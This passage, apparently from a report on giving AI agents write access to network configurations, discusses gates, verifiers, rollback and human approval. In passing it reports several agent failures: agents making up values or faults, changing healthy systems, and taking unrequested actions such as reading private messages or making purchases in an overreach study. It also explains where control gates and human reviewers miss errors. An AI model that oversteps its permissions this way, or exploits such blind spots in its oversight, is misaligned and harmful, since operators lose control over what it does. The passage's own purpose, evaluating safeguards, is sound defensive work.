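| Clark and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.5 | 2026 | 79% of failures repaired |

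The low scores in NetArena are weak evidence about current agents, because GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 are at least two generations old. In *NetConfArena*, where every model faced the same tasks, the newer and larger models did far better. Developers have released stronger models since these tests, though comparable results for them on networks are hard to find. The failure rates above are therefore probably too high for today's best agents.

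But even with a better model, changes still need to be measured separately. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse with its reasoning mode on, partly because it sometimes tried several actions in one turn, received an error, and submitted the task without changing anything. A company that turned on that mode after a trial, expecting an improvement, might see worse results.

### Few write-capable systems and no independently assessed rollback

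Bilal and colleagues also looked for evidence outside benchmarks, surveying 185 papers, standards and other records. Only 28 of these directly evaluate language-model components or agents on operational tasks. Thirteen of the 28 are operational systems, which the survey sorts into rungs, and the rest are mostly benchmarks and frameworks. Eight of the 13 systems are read-only, and five propose changes or make limited ones.

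The two groups also differ in where their developers tested them. Six of the eight read-only systems have evidence from production, such as real incidents or deployment reports. Only one of the five that can propose or make changes has evidence from an operational case, and the other four ran in controlled settings. None of the 13 demonstrates an independently assessed rollback.

Bilal and colleagues use the term "capability-assurance gap" for this pattern, in which there is less evidence about agents that have more authority. The gap is in what researchers have shown, so it does not prove that agents with write access perform badly. Companies may have useful systems they have never described publicly. Operators who follow the usual advice would also deploy read-only systems first, which would produce more evidence about reading even if agents were equally good at reading and writing.

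Thirteen systems are too few to estimate how common any safeguard is, and the survey makes no such estimate. For the example company, the gap mainly means that it will have to produce most of the evidence about changes itself when it considers write access, although it can find others' production results for tools that diagnose faults.

### What emulated networks can show

An emulator lets researchers see the consequences of a bad command without harming anyone. In *FaulT-Bench*, real routing programs choose the paths and the Linux kernel forwards the packets, so a wrong route misdirects traffic. *NetConfArena* runs vendors' router software, which also reproduces details such as the rule that silently replaced another. Failures in these emulators are good evidence that an agent can misunderstand a configuration, because such misunderstandings do not depend on physical hardware.

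Success in an emulator is harder to carry over to a production network. Zhou and colleagues do not claim that an agent that succeeds in their emulator is ready for deployment. They note that production networks have noisy or missing measurements, a mix of tools, and hidden dependencies, and drift from their documented state. The networks in *NetConfArena* are small, and its tests don't cover congestion, delay, rollback or equipment from several vendors. An emulator might also have missed the crash at Rogers, because virtual routers may run out of memory at a different point or fail in a different way than physical ones.

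Emulator benchmarks can also make agents look worse than they would in practice. Many of the benchmark tasks involve setting up a routing protocol from scratch, whereas the example company's agent mostly re-enables ports. Engineers would also normally give the agent runbooks and examples from the company's own network. A benchmark failure rate is therefore a poor estimate of how often the agent would fail at port fixes.

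The company could test the agent under conditions closer to its own by emulating part of its network. It could load the real configurations of the trial switches, let the agent repair faults that have occurred before, and check after every command whether anything that used to work has stopped working. It should include the trial's healthy-network tickets, where the agent should change nothing.

### Can gates make up for an unreliable agent?

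Supporters of write access can reply that nobody should rely on the model alone, and that safety should be judged for the agent and its gates together.

Asadli, Hoffman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic Configuration Repair for Computer Networks*, offer some support for this reply. They gave agents 231 broken configurations for simulated networks of up to 754 devices, along with a list of the properties that each network violated. Some agents could also use a verifier, a program that calculates how traffic would flow under a proposed configuration. The researchers counted the properties that each repair fixed, left broken, or newly broke:

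- Fix score = fixed / (fixed + unfixed + newly broken)
- Regression rate = newly broken / (fixed + unfixed + newly broken)

| Model | Fix score without and with verifier | Regression rate without and with verifier |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 45.2% and 40.8% | 4.4% and 1.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 18.6% and 20.0% | 5.6% and 2.9% |

The verifier reduced new damage for both models, but GPT-5 mini also fixed less. Asadli and colleagues suggest that the extra checks made it more cautious. That is probably a good trade for an agent that can change a live network, since an engineer can deal with a fault the agent leaves alone.

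Some damage remained because the agents could consult this verifier but did not have to act on its results. A gate that rejected every repair that newly broke a property would have reduced the regression rate to zero in this test. But the verifier checked the same list of properties that was used for the final scoring. A real company has no complete list of what its network must do, and a gate cannot protect a connection that is missing from its list.

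Suppose an agent's changes are wrong 14.8% of the time, the failure rate of the best setting in *NetConfArena*. Under the earlier decision rule, with the same assumed harms and savings, unsupervised port fixes would be worthwhile if gates stopped more than about 42% of the wrong ones. For routing edits, the gates would have to stop about 99.8%. This counts every failed task as a harmful change, which is too pessimistic because some failures leave the network unchanged. Still, gates can make up for a weak agent much more easily on port fixes than on routing.

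Changes that are valid but unnecessary are also hard for gates to catch. An agent that invents a fault might restart a healthy service without violating any policy or disrupting any route. To prevent this, a gate has to require evidence that the fault exists. For the company's port fixes, the gate could let the agent re-enable a port only if the switch itself reports that it shut the port down after errors. A routing edit has no such simple test, because the switch can report which route it uses but not which route the company wanted.

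## How a change is checked, applied and undone

Unlike a port fix, a routing edit needs several checks before it takes effect, and a way back if those checks miss something.

Suppose the example company opens a new office. Forty of the 100 trial switches also act as routers, and each has a route filter listing the networks whose routes it accepts. The new office's network isn't listed, so machines behind those switches can't reach it. The agent drafts a change that adds one entry to the filter on each of the 40 switches. The agent may only propose routing edits, so an engineer decides whether to go ahead. If the engineer approves, a deployment program with no language model runs the checks and applies the change.

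The agent could easily make either of two mistakes. It might replace the whole list with the new entry, and the switches would reject the routes to everything else, including the station engineers log in from. Or it might write an entry that covers too many addresses, so that the switches also accept a route to the card-payment network, which office computers must not reach.

### Syntax, policy and reachability

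*NETCONF Protocol* (Enns, 2011; RFC 6241) defines an operation for validating a configuration before a device uses it. A device that supports the operation must at least check for syntax errors. It may also check for missing values, references to things that don't exist, and violations of its data model. The replaced list and the over-wide entry would both pass, because each is a valid configuration.

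Policy checks compare the draft with the company's own rules. A rule that such a change may add one entry and remove none would block the replaced list. They can also cover values that a device would accept but that deserve caution. Smith and Pai let an agent set the cost of a link in the routing protocol OSPF to anything from 1 to 65,534, but recommend human approval for 65,535, which has a special meaning in OSPF.

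To catch the over-wide entry, the company needs a verifier, which works out every device's routes from the configurations and follows traffic from each source to see where it would end up. Let R_before be the set of pairs of machines that can communicate now, and R_after the set after the change. A contains the pairs that the change should connect, D those it should disconnect, and F those that must never communicate. The change passes if

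- R_after = (R_before ∪ A) − D
- R_after ∩ F = ∅

For the new office, A contains the pairs that link the office to machines behind the 40 switches, and D is empty. The replaced list fails because it removes many existing pairs from R_after. The over-wide entry fails because it adds pairs that are in F but not in A.

Comparing R_after with R_before protects connections that nobody listed, such as those to a branch office that the task did not mention. But it also preserves existing mistakes. If office computers can already reach the payment network, only the check against F will reveal it.

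Engineers couldn't do this by testing live connections, because the 2,000 switches alone form nearly four million ordered pairs, and a live test can't show what a future change would do.

The verifier also has to check the network while the change is only partly in place. There are 39 partial states to check if the program updates the 40 switches in a fixed order, and more than a trillion if it can update them in any order. Bilal and colleagues regard finding a new configuration as only one part of the problem, and deploying it without temporary disruption as the real challenge. They also point out that a proven verifier can justify having a gate, but does not show that an AI agent has used that gate successfully.

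### Rehearsing the change

A verifier usually calculates which routes the network will settle on, but not what happens before it settles. The company can rehearse the change in an emulator, or in a digital twin, which is a model of the network that uses live data from the real one. The Internet-Draft *Network Digital Twin and Agentic AI based Architecture for AI-driven Network Operations* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a twin that stores data collected from the network, builds models from it, and lets agents test changes, software updates and new protocols on those models.

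Rehearsing a change in this environment, which Wu and colleagues call "risk-free", cannot harm the live network. Deciding to apply the change afterwards still carries risk, because an engineer may apply a bad change that worked in an inaccurate twin.

An emulator can reveal quirks of the vendor's software that a verifier's designers overlooked, as *NetConfArena* did, and show how long routes take to settle. If they take 20 seconds after the filter change, the company can use that figure to decide how long to wait before testing the live switches.

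### A change that expires unless someone confirms it

The deployment program starts with one switch. It uses NETCONF to edit the switch's candidate configuration, a draft that some devices keep, without affecting traffic. It then makes a confirmed commit, which puts the draft into use for a limited time.

1. The program locks the switch's candidate and running configurations so that nobody else can edit them, and saves a copy of the current version. Under Smith and Pai's rules for autonomous agents, a change must not proceed if this copy fails, and the company applies the same rule here.
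2. It adds the new entry to the candidate and asks the switch to validate the result.
3. It sends a confirmed commit with a timer of 120 seconds. The switch starts using the new filter. If the switch cannot apply every part of the candidate, it has to keep its old configuration.
4. The program waits for routes to settle and tests the switch.
5. If the tests pass, the program sends an ordinary commit, which makes the change permanent. If they fail, it cancels the change, and the switch restores the old configuration immediately.

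If the switch receives no confirmation before the timer expires (600 seconds by default), it restores the old configuration itself. It must also do so if it reboots during that time or if the session that sent the commit ends. The program can turn off the session rule, which is useful when a change is likely to interrupt its connection briefly, but the timer still applies.

The timer is most useful when a change cuts off management access. If the replaced list got past every check, the switch would lose its route to the management station, and the program could not send a command to undo the change. With a confirmed commit, the switch already has the old configuration and will return to it after the deadline without any message from outside. Juniper's *Commit the Candidate Configuration Only After Confirmation Using NETCONF*, a guide from the equipment maker, describes using the automatic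 rollback to restore access in this way.

The protection depends on what the program tests before it confirms the change. If the program checked only that it could still log in, it would make the over-wide entry permanent. An open session is also weak evidence that new logins work, so the program should open a second session to test them. Before confirming the change in the first session, it should also check that connections to the new office and a sample of existing services succeed, and that connections to the payment network fail.

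A shorter rollback timer limits how long an outage from a bad change can last, but leaves less time for tests. A bad change that disconnects one switch for two minutes causes two switch-minutes of lost service. If the program changed all 40 switches at once with the default ten-minute timer, the same error could cause 400 switch-minutes of lost service.

In an expired draft, Zeng and colleagues show a controller adding an interface, setting a 120-second timer on the change, and confirming it after a connectivity check. If the timer expires, they suggest applying the change again with a longer timer or fixing the cause. An agent should not choose the longer timer by itself, because a change that had cut off access would do so again, for longer. The draft also defines an error code for a failed rollback and gives manual intervention as the remedy, so the company still needs another way to reach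 its switches.

Confirmed commit has other limits. It is optional, so the program has to check that each switch supports it. It covers configuration changes, not operations such as resetting a routing session. Enns warns that a rollback can remove changes someone else made in the meantime, so the program locks the configuration first. If a device keeps a separate start-up configuration, the program also has to copy the confirmed version there, or the new entry will disappear at the next reboot.

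### From one switch to 40

Each switch runs its own timer, and nothing in the standard makes 40 switches succeed or fail together, so the company needs a plan for the whole group. It might update one switch, then four more, then the other 35, and stop if any test fails.

The switches the company updates early should differ from one another. Suppose four of the 40 run older software that handles the new entry wrongly. If the company picks five switches at random, it has a 43% chance of including at least one of those four. If it instead includes a switch with each software version, it is certain to test the older software before the final stage.

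After each stage, the program needs fresh measurements. Wu and colleagues describe what operators do by hand after a change: they make test connections, monitor traffic and check table entries. The program can do the same, but it also has to separate the effect of the change from whatever else is happening on the network. It can use the switches that it has not yet updated as a comparison. If b₁ and a₁ are the average packet loss on the updated switches before and after the change, and b₀ and a₀ are the figures for the others, then

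estimated effect = (a₁ − b₁) − (a₀ − b₀)

For example, if packet loss rises from 0.1% to 0.5% on the updated switches and from 0.1% to 0.4% on the others, the change may be responsible for only 0.1 percentage points of the increase. The rest would then have some other cause, and undoing the change would not fix it. The comparison is less reliable if the change also affects traffic through the other switches, as many routing edits do.

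If the new filter causes trouble in the second stage, the program can restore the saved copies on all five switches. It should restore the switches in the reverse of the order in which it changed them, because the verifier has already checked the partial states this produces.

### Smith and Pai's limits on an agent that acts alone

An engineer and a deployment program handle the routing edit. Smith and Pai add limits on how much an agent in the bounded-autonomy stage can do and when. Operators may tighten these limits but should not exceed the maximums.

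| Limit | Default | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Actions per hour, across all targets | 5 | 20 |
| Actions on one target in 24 hours | 3 | 5 |
| Irreversible actions on one target in 24 hours | 1 | 2 |
| Queries to the model per hour | 20 | 60 |
| Attempts to fix one fault before referring it to a person | 3 | 5 |

The limit of one target per action still applies, and the agent may not attempt a repair whose later steps depend on the results of earlier ones, such as draining a link, changing it and restoring its traffic. Under the same rule, an agent could not manage the filter's three-stage rollout, so an engineer or a conventional program must still do it.

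A limit of five actions an hour allows 840 a week, so it would hardly ever affect an agent that makes 20 proposals a week. The limit matters when something goes wrong. If a faulty batch of cables shut down ten ports at once, the agent could re-enable five but would then have to wait or call an engineer. An agent with a bug could make at most 120 changes a day.

That figure is correct only if one central agent manages all the switches. Smith and Pai also allow an agent to run on each device, with its own counter. In that design, 2,000 agents could make 10,000 changes an hour while each kept to its limit. If they all ran the same model with the same prompt, they might all make the same mistake. The company would then also need a limit for the whole network, enforced outside the agents.

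The agent must also stop making changes while routers are working out new paths after a failure (reconverging), because a change then could interfere with the network's own repair. By default, it stops when routing measurements trigger at least two critical alarms in the same collection cycle. But one broken link can trigger two alarms, because the protocol that monitors the link and the routing session that uses it may both fail, so the default could stop the agent during a small local fault. A link that keeps going up and down could stop it for hours. Operators can raise the threshold, but the agent would then be slower to recognise a real network-wide failure.

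After each action, the agent must collect new measurements and run its fault detection again. If the target has not improved, the agent must restore the earlier state and call a person. It must not retry the same fix until a person allows it or the fault clears and returns, so the three permitted attempts presumably have to be different fixes.

Detection normally ignores repeated reports of the same fault for 300 seconds. The agent must switch this off when it checks the network after a change, or a persistent fault would look fixed. Smith and Pai don't say how long the agent should keep watching. A damaged cable might work for an hour before errors return, so the company should set a monitoring period for each action class.

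For a port fix, rollback would mean turning the port off again. The company's settings forbid the agent from turning ports off, so it could not follow the rule. If the port's state is a configuration setting, a confirmed commit would solve this problem because the switch itself would restore the old value.

### A guarded and an unguarded agent

The gates can be built into a separate program or written as instructions to the model. Filiposka (2026) compared the two designs in *Guarded Agentic AI Approach for Network Automation and Orchestration*, a presentation at a meeting on AI for research and education networks. The presentation was part of a project by GÉANT, which links such networks across Europe.

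The task was to add a VLAN to an interface or remove one from it. VLANs are labels that keep groups of traffic separate on shared equipment. Both designs changed a record in NetBox, a database that describes how a network should be set up, but neither sent the change to a switch.

In the guarded design, a conventional workflow program controls the order of the steps. One agent turns the user's request into a structured plan, others look up the device and the VLAN in NetBox, and another drafts the change and a way to undo it. Fixed code checks that the VLAN, device and interface exist, that the interface supports VLAN labels, and whether the label is already there. After a person approves, the workflow makes the change. A last agent reads NetBox again to confirm the result.

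In the unguarded design, one agent does everything under a long prompt. It has tools that can change NetBox, but its instructions are to wait for the user's approval before using them and to take identifiers from NetBox, never invent them. It verifies a change by reading the reply to its own write request, without querying the database again.

Filiposka tested three open models, gpt-oss:120b, Qwen3-coder:30b and qwen2.5:75b, and set their temperature to zero to reduce random variation in their answers. She reports that agents got stuck in loops of tool calls, returned data in the wrong format and made up values. Requiring structured output did not solve this, so the guarded design needed an extra step to check and standardise what the agents returned. NetBox lookups were the most unstable part of that design. She concludes that the unguarded design works in controlled demonstrations but is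 hard to keep stable in production.

The presentation gives no success rates, number of runs or times for either design, so it can't show how much safer the guarded design is. The case for fixed code depends instead on the earlier point that a prompt cannot enforce a rule. The presentation does identify faults that a company should test for.

Filiposka advises against letting a language model evaluate the guards, yet her guarded design uses one to confirm the result. The model's prompt includes an instruction never to invent results. Ordinary code could compare the VLAN list in NetBox with the intended list and would give the same answer every time.

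### Connections that the model of the network leaves out

A verifier can check only what its model contains. Suppose the company's card terminals reach their bank through a firewall that another team manages, and nobody has loaded the firewall's configuration into the verifier. The terminals' connection is in neither R_before nor R_after, so the verifier would pass a change that breaks it.

Adding a digital twin won't help if the twin uses the same inventory. The earlier decision rule shows how much this matters. With the values assumed there, gates have to stop more than 98% of the agent's bad routing edits before it could make them alone. If one gate misses a share m₁ of them, and a second misses a share m₂ of those that got past the first, then together they stop

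q = 1 − m₁ × m₂

Two gates that each miss 10% of errors independently would together stop 99%, which is enough. But if both relied on data that omitted the firewall, and the second gate therefore missed half of the errors that got past the first, they would stop only 95%. A live test of the card terminals after the change would add more protection than another calculation from the same data.

The company can look for gaps in the verifier's model by comparing its predictions with what happens on the network. If the verifier predicts that a connection doesn't exist but traffic records show that machines use it every day, the model is missing something.

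### An out-of-date check at AWS

A check can be correct when it is made but out of date by the time the change takes effect. *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), published by Amazon Web Services (AWS), describes how this happened at the company on 19 October 2025. The software involved did not use language models.

DynamoDB is a database service that many other AWS services depend on. One program, the DNS Planner, regularly wrote plans listing which machines should receive DynamoDB's traffic. Three copies of another program, the DNS Enactor, independently applied these plans to the company's DNS records. AWS used three copies so that the system would keep working if one failed.

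1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the plan in force and began to apply it, but met unusually long delays.
2. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans. Another Enactor took one of these and quickly applied it everywhere.
3. When it had finished, that Enactor started a clean-up to delete plans much older than its own.
4. At the same time, the delayed Enactor wrote its old plan over the newer one at DynamoDB's main address for the region. It had checked the plan's age only once, at the start, and the result was no longer true.
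5. The clean-up then deleted the old plan, which was now in use. This removed every numeric address from the DNS record, so programs could no longer find DynamoDB.

The deletion also left the system in an inconsistent state that prevented any Enactor from applying another plan, so engineers had to repair it by hand. They traced the problem to DNS in 50 minutes and restored the records after about two and a half hours.

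The wider disruption lasted over 14 hours. AWS reports that during the outage, a system lost track of many of the servers it managed. When DynamoDB returned, the system tried to re-register so many servers at once that the attempts timed out and went back into the queue. Engineers had no established procedure for this. Later, automatic health checks removed working equipment from service because network settings had not yet reached new machines. Engineers also turned off part of that automation.

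AWS disabled the Planner and Enactors worldwide until it could fix the timing fault and add protection against incorrect plans. It also said it would limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove when health checks fail.

The company's filter change could meet the same problem. The verifier might approve the change at ten in the morning, and the engineer might apply it at three. If a colleague edited a filter at noon, the approval would describe a network that no longer existed. After it locks a switch, the program should therefore compare the current configuration with the one the verifier used:

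apply only if C_now = C_verified

If they differ, the program should run the verifier again. But reachability also depends on switches that the program has not locked, so the program could compare the configurations of all relevant switches just before each stage. This would shorten the gap from five hours to seconds or minutes.

### A faulty checker at Facebook

A bug in Facebook's audit tool let through the command that caused the October 2021 outage. Communications of the ACM found that the specific command, tool and bug remained uncertain, and a company spokesman would not add to the published account.

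A company should test its checkers the same way it tests its agent. It could keep a collection of harmful changes, including the replaced list and the over-wide entry, and run them through the gates whenever someone updates a gate. By the 3/n rule, if the gates reject all of 50 independent bad changes, the company can be 95% confident that they miss fewer than about 6% of changes like those. It would need about 150 rejections, with no misses, to support the 98% that routing edits require. Even a test that large would not cover kinds of error missing from the collection.

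A different kind of gate, which reverses a change unless it is confirmed in time, would give further protection. Richard attributes Facebook's outage to configuration changes on the backbone routers. If each router had required confirmation within ten minutes, the routers might have restored the connections themselves, and engineers might not have had to travel to the data centres. This is a guess, because Facebook has not said whether the command could have used such a timer.

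Facebook reports that the loss of DNS also disabled many of the internal tools that engineers would normally have used to investigate. The example company's deployment program should therefore keep its saved configurations and the switches' numeric addresses somewhere it can reach without the network it is repairing.

Restoring the old state can itself be dangerous. When Facebook lost its backbone, electricity use at individual data centres fell by tens of megawatts. A sudden return of traffic could have overloaded electrical systems and caches, so engineers brought services back gradually. Their drills had taken services, data centres or whole regions offline, but had never simulated the loss of the backbone. Reverting hundreds of routers at once might have caused the surge that the engineers avoided, which is another reason to change a few devices at a time.

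### Changes that cannot be undone

Rollback restores the old settings but doesn't undo the effects of the wrong ones. If the over-wide entry connected an office computer to the payment network for two minutes, someone could have copied card data in that time. Restarting a router drops the calls passing through it, and a crashed router may need a technician before it can load its old configuration.

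Smith and Pai let the agent take an irreversible action only for faults of the highest severity. This makes sense for most faults, but it gives the agent the most freedom to make permanent changes when the network is already in serious trouble. The company could instead leave all irreversible actions to people, except for a few it has approved in advance.

Even a harmless irreversible action can make a check give the wrong result. Clearing an error counter is near the bottom of Smith and Pai's scale of disruption, but an agent cannot restore the counter to its old value. If fault detection relies on the total number of errors, the port will seem to have recovered as soon as the agent clears the counter. The company should measure errors per minute instead, and save the old count before the agent clears it.

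Time can also make a reversible change harder to undo. Engineers might add five more networks to the new filter in the month before the company finds a fault in it. Restoring the month-old copy would then disconnect all five. The program should instead draft a new change that removes only the faulty entry and put it through the same checks as the original.

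## What human approval catches and what it misses

Rollback cannot repair every kind of damage, so the company relies on an engineer to stop a bad routing edit that has passed the automated gates. The earlier decision rule assumed that this engineer would catch every wrong change. Many people in the industry also expect humans to stay involved. Venkat Pullela of Keysight, which sells network test equipment, told RCR Wireless that AI was "like an intern" and that his "gut feeling" was that autonomous networks would evolve with humans in the loop. But experiments give some reason to doubt that those humans would notice a bad change.

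### Four forms of human control

Human control of an agent can take at least four forms, which differ most in what happens when nobody responds.

| Form of control | Example | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each change | An engineer approves a routing edit before a program applies it | The change waits |
| Approval of an action class in advance | Engineers list port fixes for single desks as allowed | The agent makes the change |
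| Veto period | The agent announces a change and waits 15 minutes for objections | The change goes ahead after 15 minutes |
| Supervision with power to stop | An engineer watches the agent work and can halt it | The agent carries on |

At the approved-write stage, a person approves each change. Under bounded autonomy, a person approves a class of actions in advance, and the company can add a veto period or live supervision.

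A veto period works only if somebody reads the announcement. If the agent announces a change at three in the morning while everyone is asleep, the wait delays the change without making it safer. *Teammates Instead of Tools*, a 2022 experiment on people working with several agents, found that participants correctly identified more targets when the agents needed their consent or acted unless vetoed than when participants did the work manually. That is evidence for sharing work with agents, but not evidence that people can stop a bad action.

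Supervision has a different weakness, which is that people stop paying attention when little happens. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper on industrial process control, cites research showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on such a display for more than about half an hour. The example company's agent makes a proposal only about once every two working hours, so an engineer who had to watch it continuously would soon lose focus.

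### What a reviewer needs

Bilal and colleagues argue that a reviewer should not have to judge a change from a chat transcript. They propose a review bundle that the company can score, archive and replay:

R = (Δ, Pre, Checks, Canary, Rollback, Ptrs(E))

Δ is the exact difference between the old and new configurations, and Pre is the conditions that must hold before the change starts. Canary is the plan for a staged rollout, and Ptrs(E) are links into E, the record of the agent's tool calls. For the filter change that connects the new office, the bundle might contain the following.

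| Part | Contents |
|---|---|
| Exact difference | One entry added to the route filter on each of 40 switches, none removed |
| Preconditions | The switches still have the configurations that the verifier used, and no other change is in progress |
| Completed checks | Syntax, policy and reachability checks passed at 10:00 |
| Rollout plan | One switch, then four, then 35 |
| Rollback triggers | A new login fails, an existing service stops, or the payment network becomes reachable |
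| Links to evidence | The office's ticket, the company's address plan and the verifier's full output |

Suppose the ticket gives the wrong address range, one that belongs to the company's test laboratory. The agent copies the range into the filter entry and into the list of connections that the change should create. The verifier finds that the change creates exactly those connections, so the change passes. The engineer opens the address plan, sees that the range belongs to the laboratory, and stops the change. The gates missed the error because they all relied on the address in the ticket.

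Cui and colleagues give the reviewer four choices: approve, reject, modify or defer. If the reviewer corrects the address, the program has to run every check again, because the earlier results were for the wrong entry. It should then apply only the version she finally approves. The system then records the time, the agent, her decision and the command it executed.

Cui and colleagues also want the reviewer to see what would probably happen if nobody acted. If the office opens on Monday and today is Wednesday, the engineer can safely defer the change while she asks who wrote the ticket. During an outage, this kind of information might justify a quicker decision.

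Telemetry and documents may not mention planned maintenance, exceptions for particular customers, or how much risk the organisation will accept. Human review is probably most valuable for supplying such facts, but an engineer is unlikely to compare 40 filters more reliably than a program can.

Bilal and colleagues acknowledge that a good bundle does not guarantee a good decision. Cui and colleagues list automation bias, the tendency to trust automated recommendations too readily, among the open research problems.

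### What people approved in two experiments

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers reviewed actions proposed by an agent that handled email, documents and purchasing. In one scenario, the user had told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent later asked to send the auditor a file, which looked harmless unless the reviewer knew that the agent had built it from raw invoice rows.

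Each volunteer used one of four interfaces and judged six safe requests and six unsafe ones.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
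| The same facts, organised around a summary of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. It is uncertain whether the summary works better than the log. After adjustment, the summary reduced unsafe approvals by an estimated 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the plausible range ran from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. When the violation depended on a chain of earlier steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either interface.

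The volunteers were not network engineers, so these rates don't predict how many bad routing edits an engineer would approve. The study also used many unsafe requests, half of the total. If only 2% of the company's proposals are wrong, its reviewers may look less carefully after weeks without finding a bad one.

Harmful combinations of changes also occur in networks. One edit might let a contractor's computers reach a file server, and another, a week later, might let that server reach the payment network. Each could look reasonable alone, but together they give an intruder on the contractor's network a route to card data. A bundle that shows only the latest change would hide this, so bundles should also list recent changes to the same systems.

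The second experiment, reported in Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), tested approval in advance. In it, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for.

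Participants in one group approved or denied every action. In the second group, a model let some actions through and referred the rest to the participant, including all seven unrequested ones. Participants in the third group set rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

| Group | Unrequested actions blocked | Approval rate when asked about one |
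|---|---|---|
| Approved each action | 59.6% | 40.3% |
| Model referred some actions | 53.9% | 46.1% |
| Set rules in advance | 39.6% | 66.8% |

The group with rules blocked the least. Its members chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off most decisions until the agent was about to act, and then they usually approved the action. Members approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group when asked, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

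The approval rate may be high partly because people who chose "never" for a category received no requests about it, which probably left more permissive people to answer them. But this can't explain the whole difference, because 60% of all unrequested actions went ahead in the group that could set "never" rules, even counting the actions those rules blocked, compared with 40% in the group that approved each action.

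Yan's measure does not show how much harm people allowed. For example, nearly everyone let the agent make an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, which the user might have welcomed. Yan also recruited extra people only for the group with rules, so assignment to groups was not fully random. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the difference between that group and the group that approved each action remained statistically reliable.

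For the example company, an "ask" rule for routing edits means approving each change, so it depends just as much on the reviewer. Only "allow" and "never" rules decide in advance whether an edit can go ahead. The company also shouldn't judge its oversight by how confident its engineers feel, because participants in all three of Yan's groups reported feeling a similarly high level of control.

People may also stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 user reports about AI agents and files, and found that human review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let actions through automatically, sometimes to avoid answering hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request showed a command but not its effect. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine whatever the script contains. These are reports of problems, so they can't show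 how often approval works.

### How good a reviewer has to be

The earlier decision rule can allow for imperfect reviewers. Let m be the share of wrong changes that the reviewer misses, among those that got past the gates. With p, q, H and S as before, approval is worth the wait if

p(1 − q)(1 − m)H > (1 − p)S

For the company's routing edits, the left side is $1,000 × (1 − m) and the right side is $196, so approval is worthwhile unless the reviewer misses more than about 80% of the errors. For port fixes, approval isn't worth the delay even with a perfect reviewer.

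A mediocre reviewer is thus much better than none for routing edits, but considerable risk remains. If m were 24%, the lowest rate of unsafe approvals in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the expected loss would be about $240 per edit. The true figure could be higher because the gates have already removed the easier errors. The reviewer also sees a list of passed checks, which may discourage her from looking further.

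### What automation does to skill

An engineer who rarely repairs a network may become worse at judging repairs. Bainbridge argues that people lose skills they do not use, so an experienced operator who monitors an automated process for a long time may become an inexperienced one. She describes studies in which experienced operators brought a process smoothly to a new setting with few actions, while inexperienced operators made it swing above and below the target.

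Taking over also requires diagnosis, and people recall knowledge less efficiently when they seldom use it. Yet operators usually take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which is when they need the most skill. In the example company, an agent that handles every ordinary port fault would leave engineers with only the unusual ones.

Bainbridge's paper is an argument based on earlier studies. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) pooled the results of 18 experiments. As the degree of automation rose, people did routine work better and had a lower workload, but they understood the situation less well and performed worse when the automation failed. These losses were most likely once automation moved from analysing information to selecting actions.

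In the staged approach, engineers' skills might decline as early as the propose stage, when the agent suggests changes but does not yet have permission to make them.

A later experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) gave participants in a simulated air traffic control task more or less automated help in detecting conflicts between aircraft. When the automation missed a conflict, participants who had less help resolved it faster.

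Jamieson and Skraaning doubt experiments like these, as well as models of automation, because they think simple and complex systems are fundamentally different. Their objection is a good reason not to apply a number from an air traffic simulation to network engineers. It does not show that engineers keep their skills, so the company should measure this itself.

### Fewer approvals, planted errors and manual practice

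Companies could respond to this evidence by asking for fewer approvals and preparing them better. If the company lets its agent make desk-port fixes alone, its engineers can spend their review time on routing edits and on ports that link switches. At 33 seconds each, 20 approvals a week take 11 minutes, which an engineer could instead spend on the one routing edit.

Fewer approval requests are not enough to make people better at rejecting actions they didn't ask for. Yan's participants with standing rules received an average of 10.9 requests instead of 18, yet approved a larger share of the unrequested actions they saw. The session lasted only about 11 minutes, too short to test whether fewer requests prevent fatigue over months.

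The company can also plant errors to find out what its reviewers miss. Each week, it could add one deliberately wrong proposal to the 20 real ones. This would raise the share of bad proposals from about one in 50 to one in 15, which might keep reviewers more alert. As with the test of the gates, if reviewers caught all of the first 50 planted errors, that would put their miss rate below about 6% for errors of that kind.

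The planted errors have to be ones that the gates would pass, such as a valid filter entry for the wrong office. Otherwise, the test would measure how well reviewers catch errors they never normally see. The deployment program must block a planted change even if someone approves it, and the company should test this block in a laboratory first. The company should also tell engineers that the tests exist and leave the planted errors out of the agent's own record.

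Practice can slow the loss of skill. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or having them practice in a simulator if that was impractical. The company already plans to have engineers write one port fix in five unaided, which would also give them about four manual diagnoses a week.

Rare failures need separate drills. In one, engineers could restore an emulated network after a bad routing edit, without the agent or the normal management path. If the company records how long each drill takes, it can see whether its engineers are getting slower as the agent does more of the work.

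### Stopping, pausing and returning to monitoring

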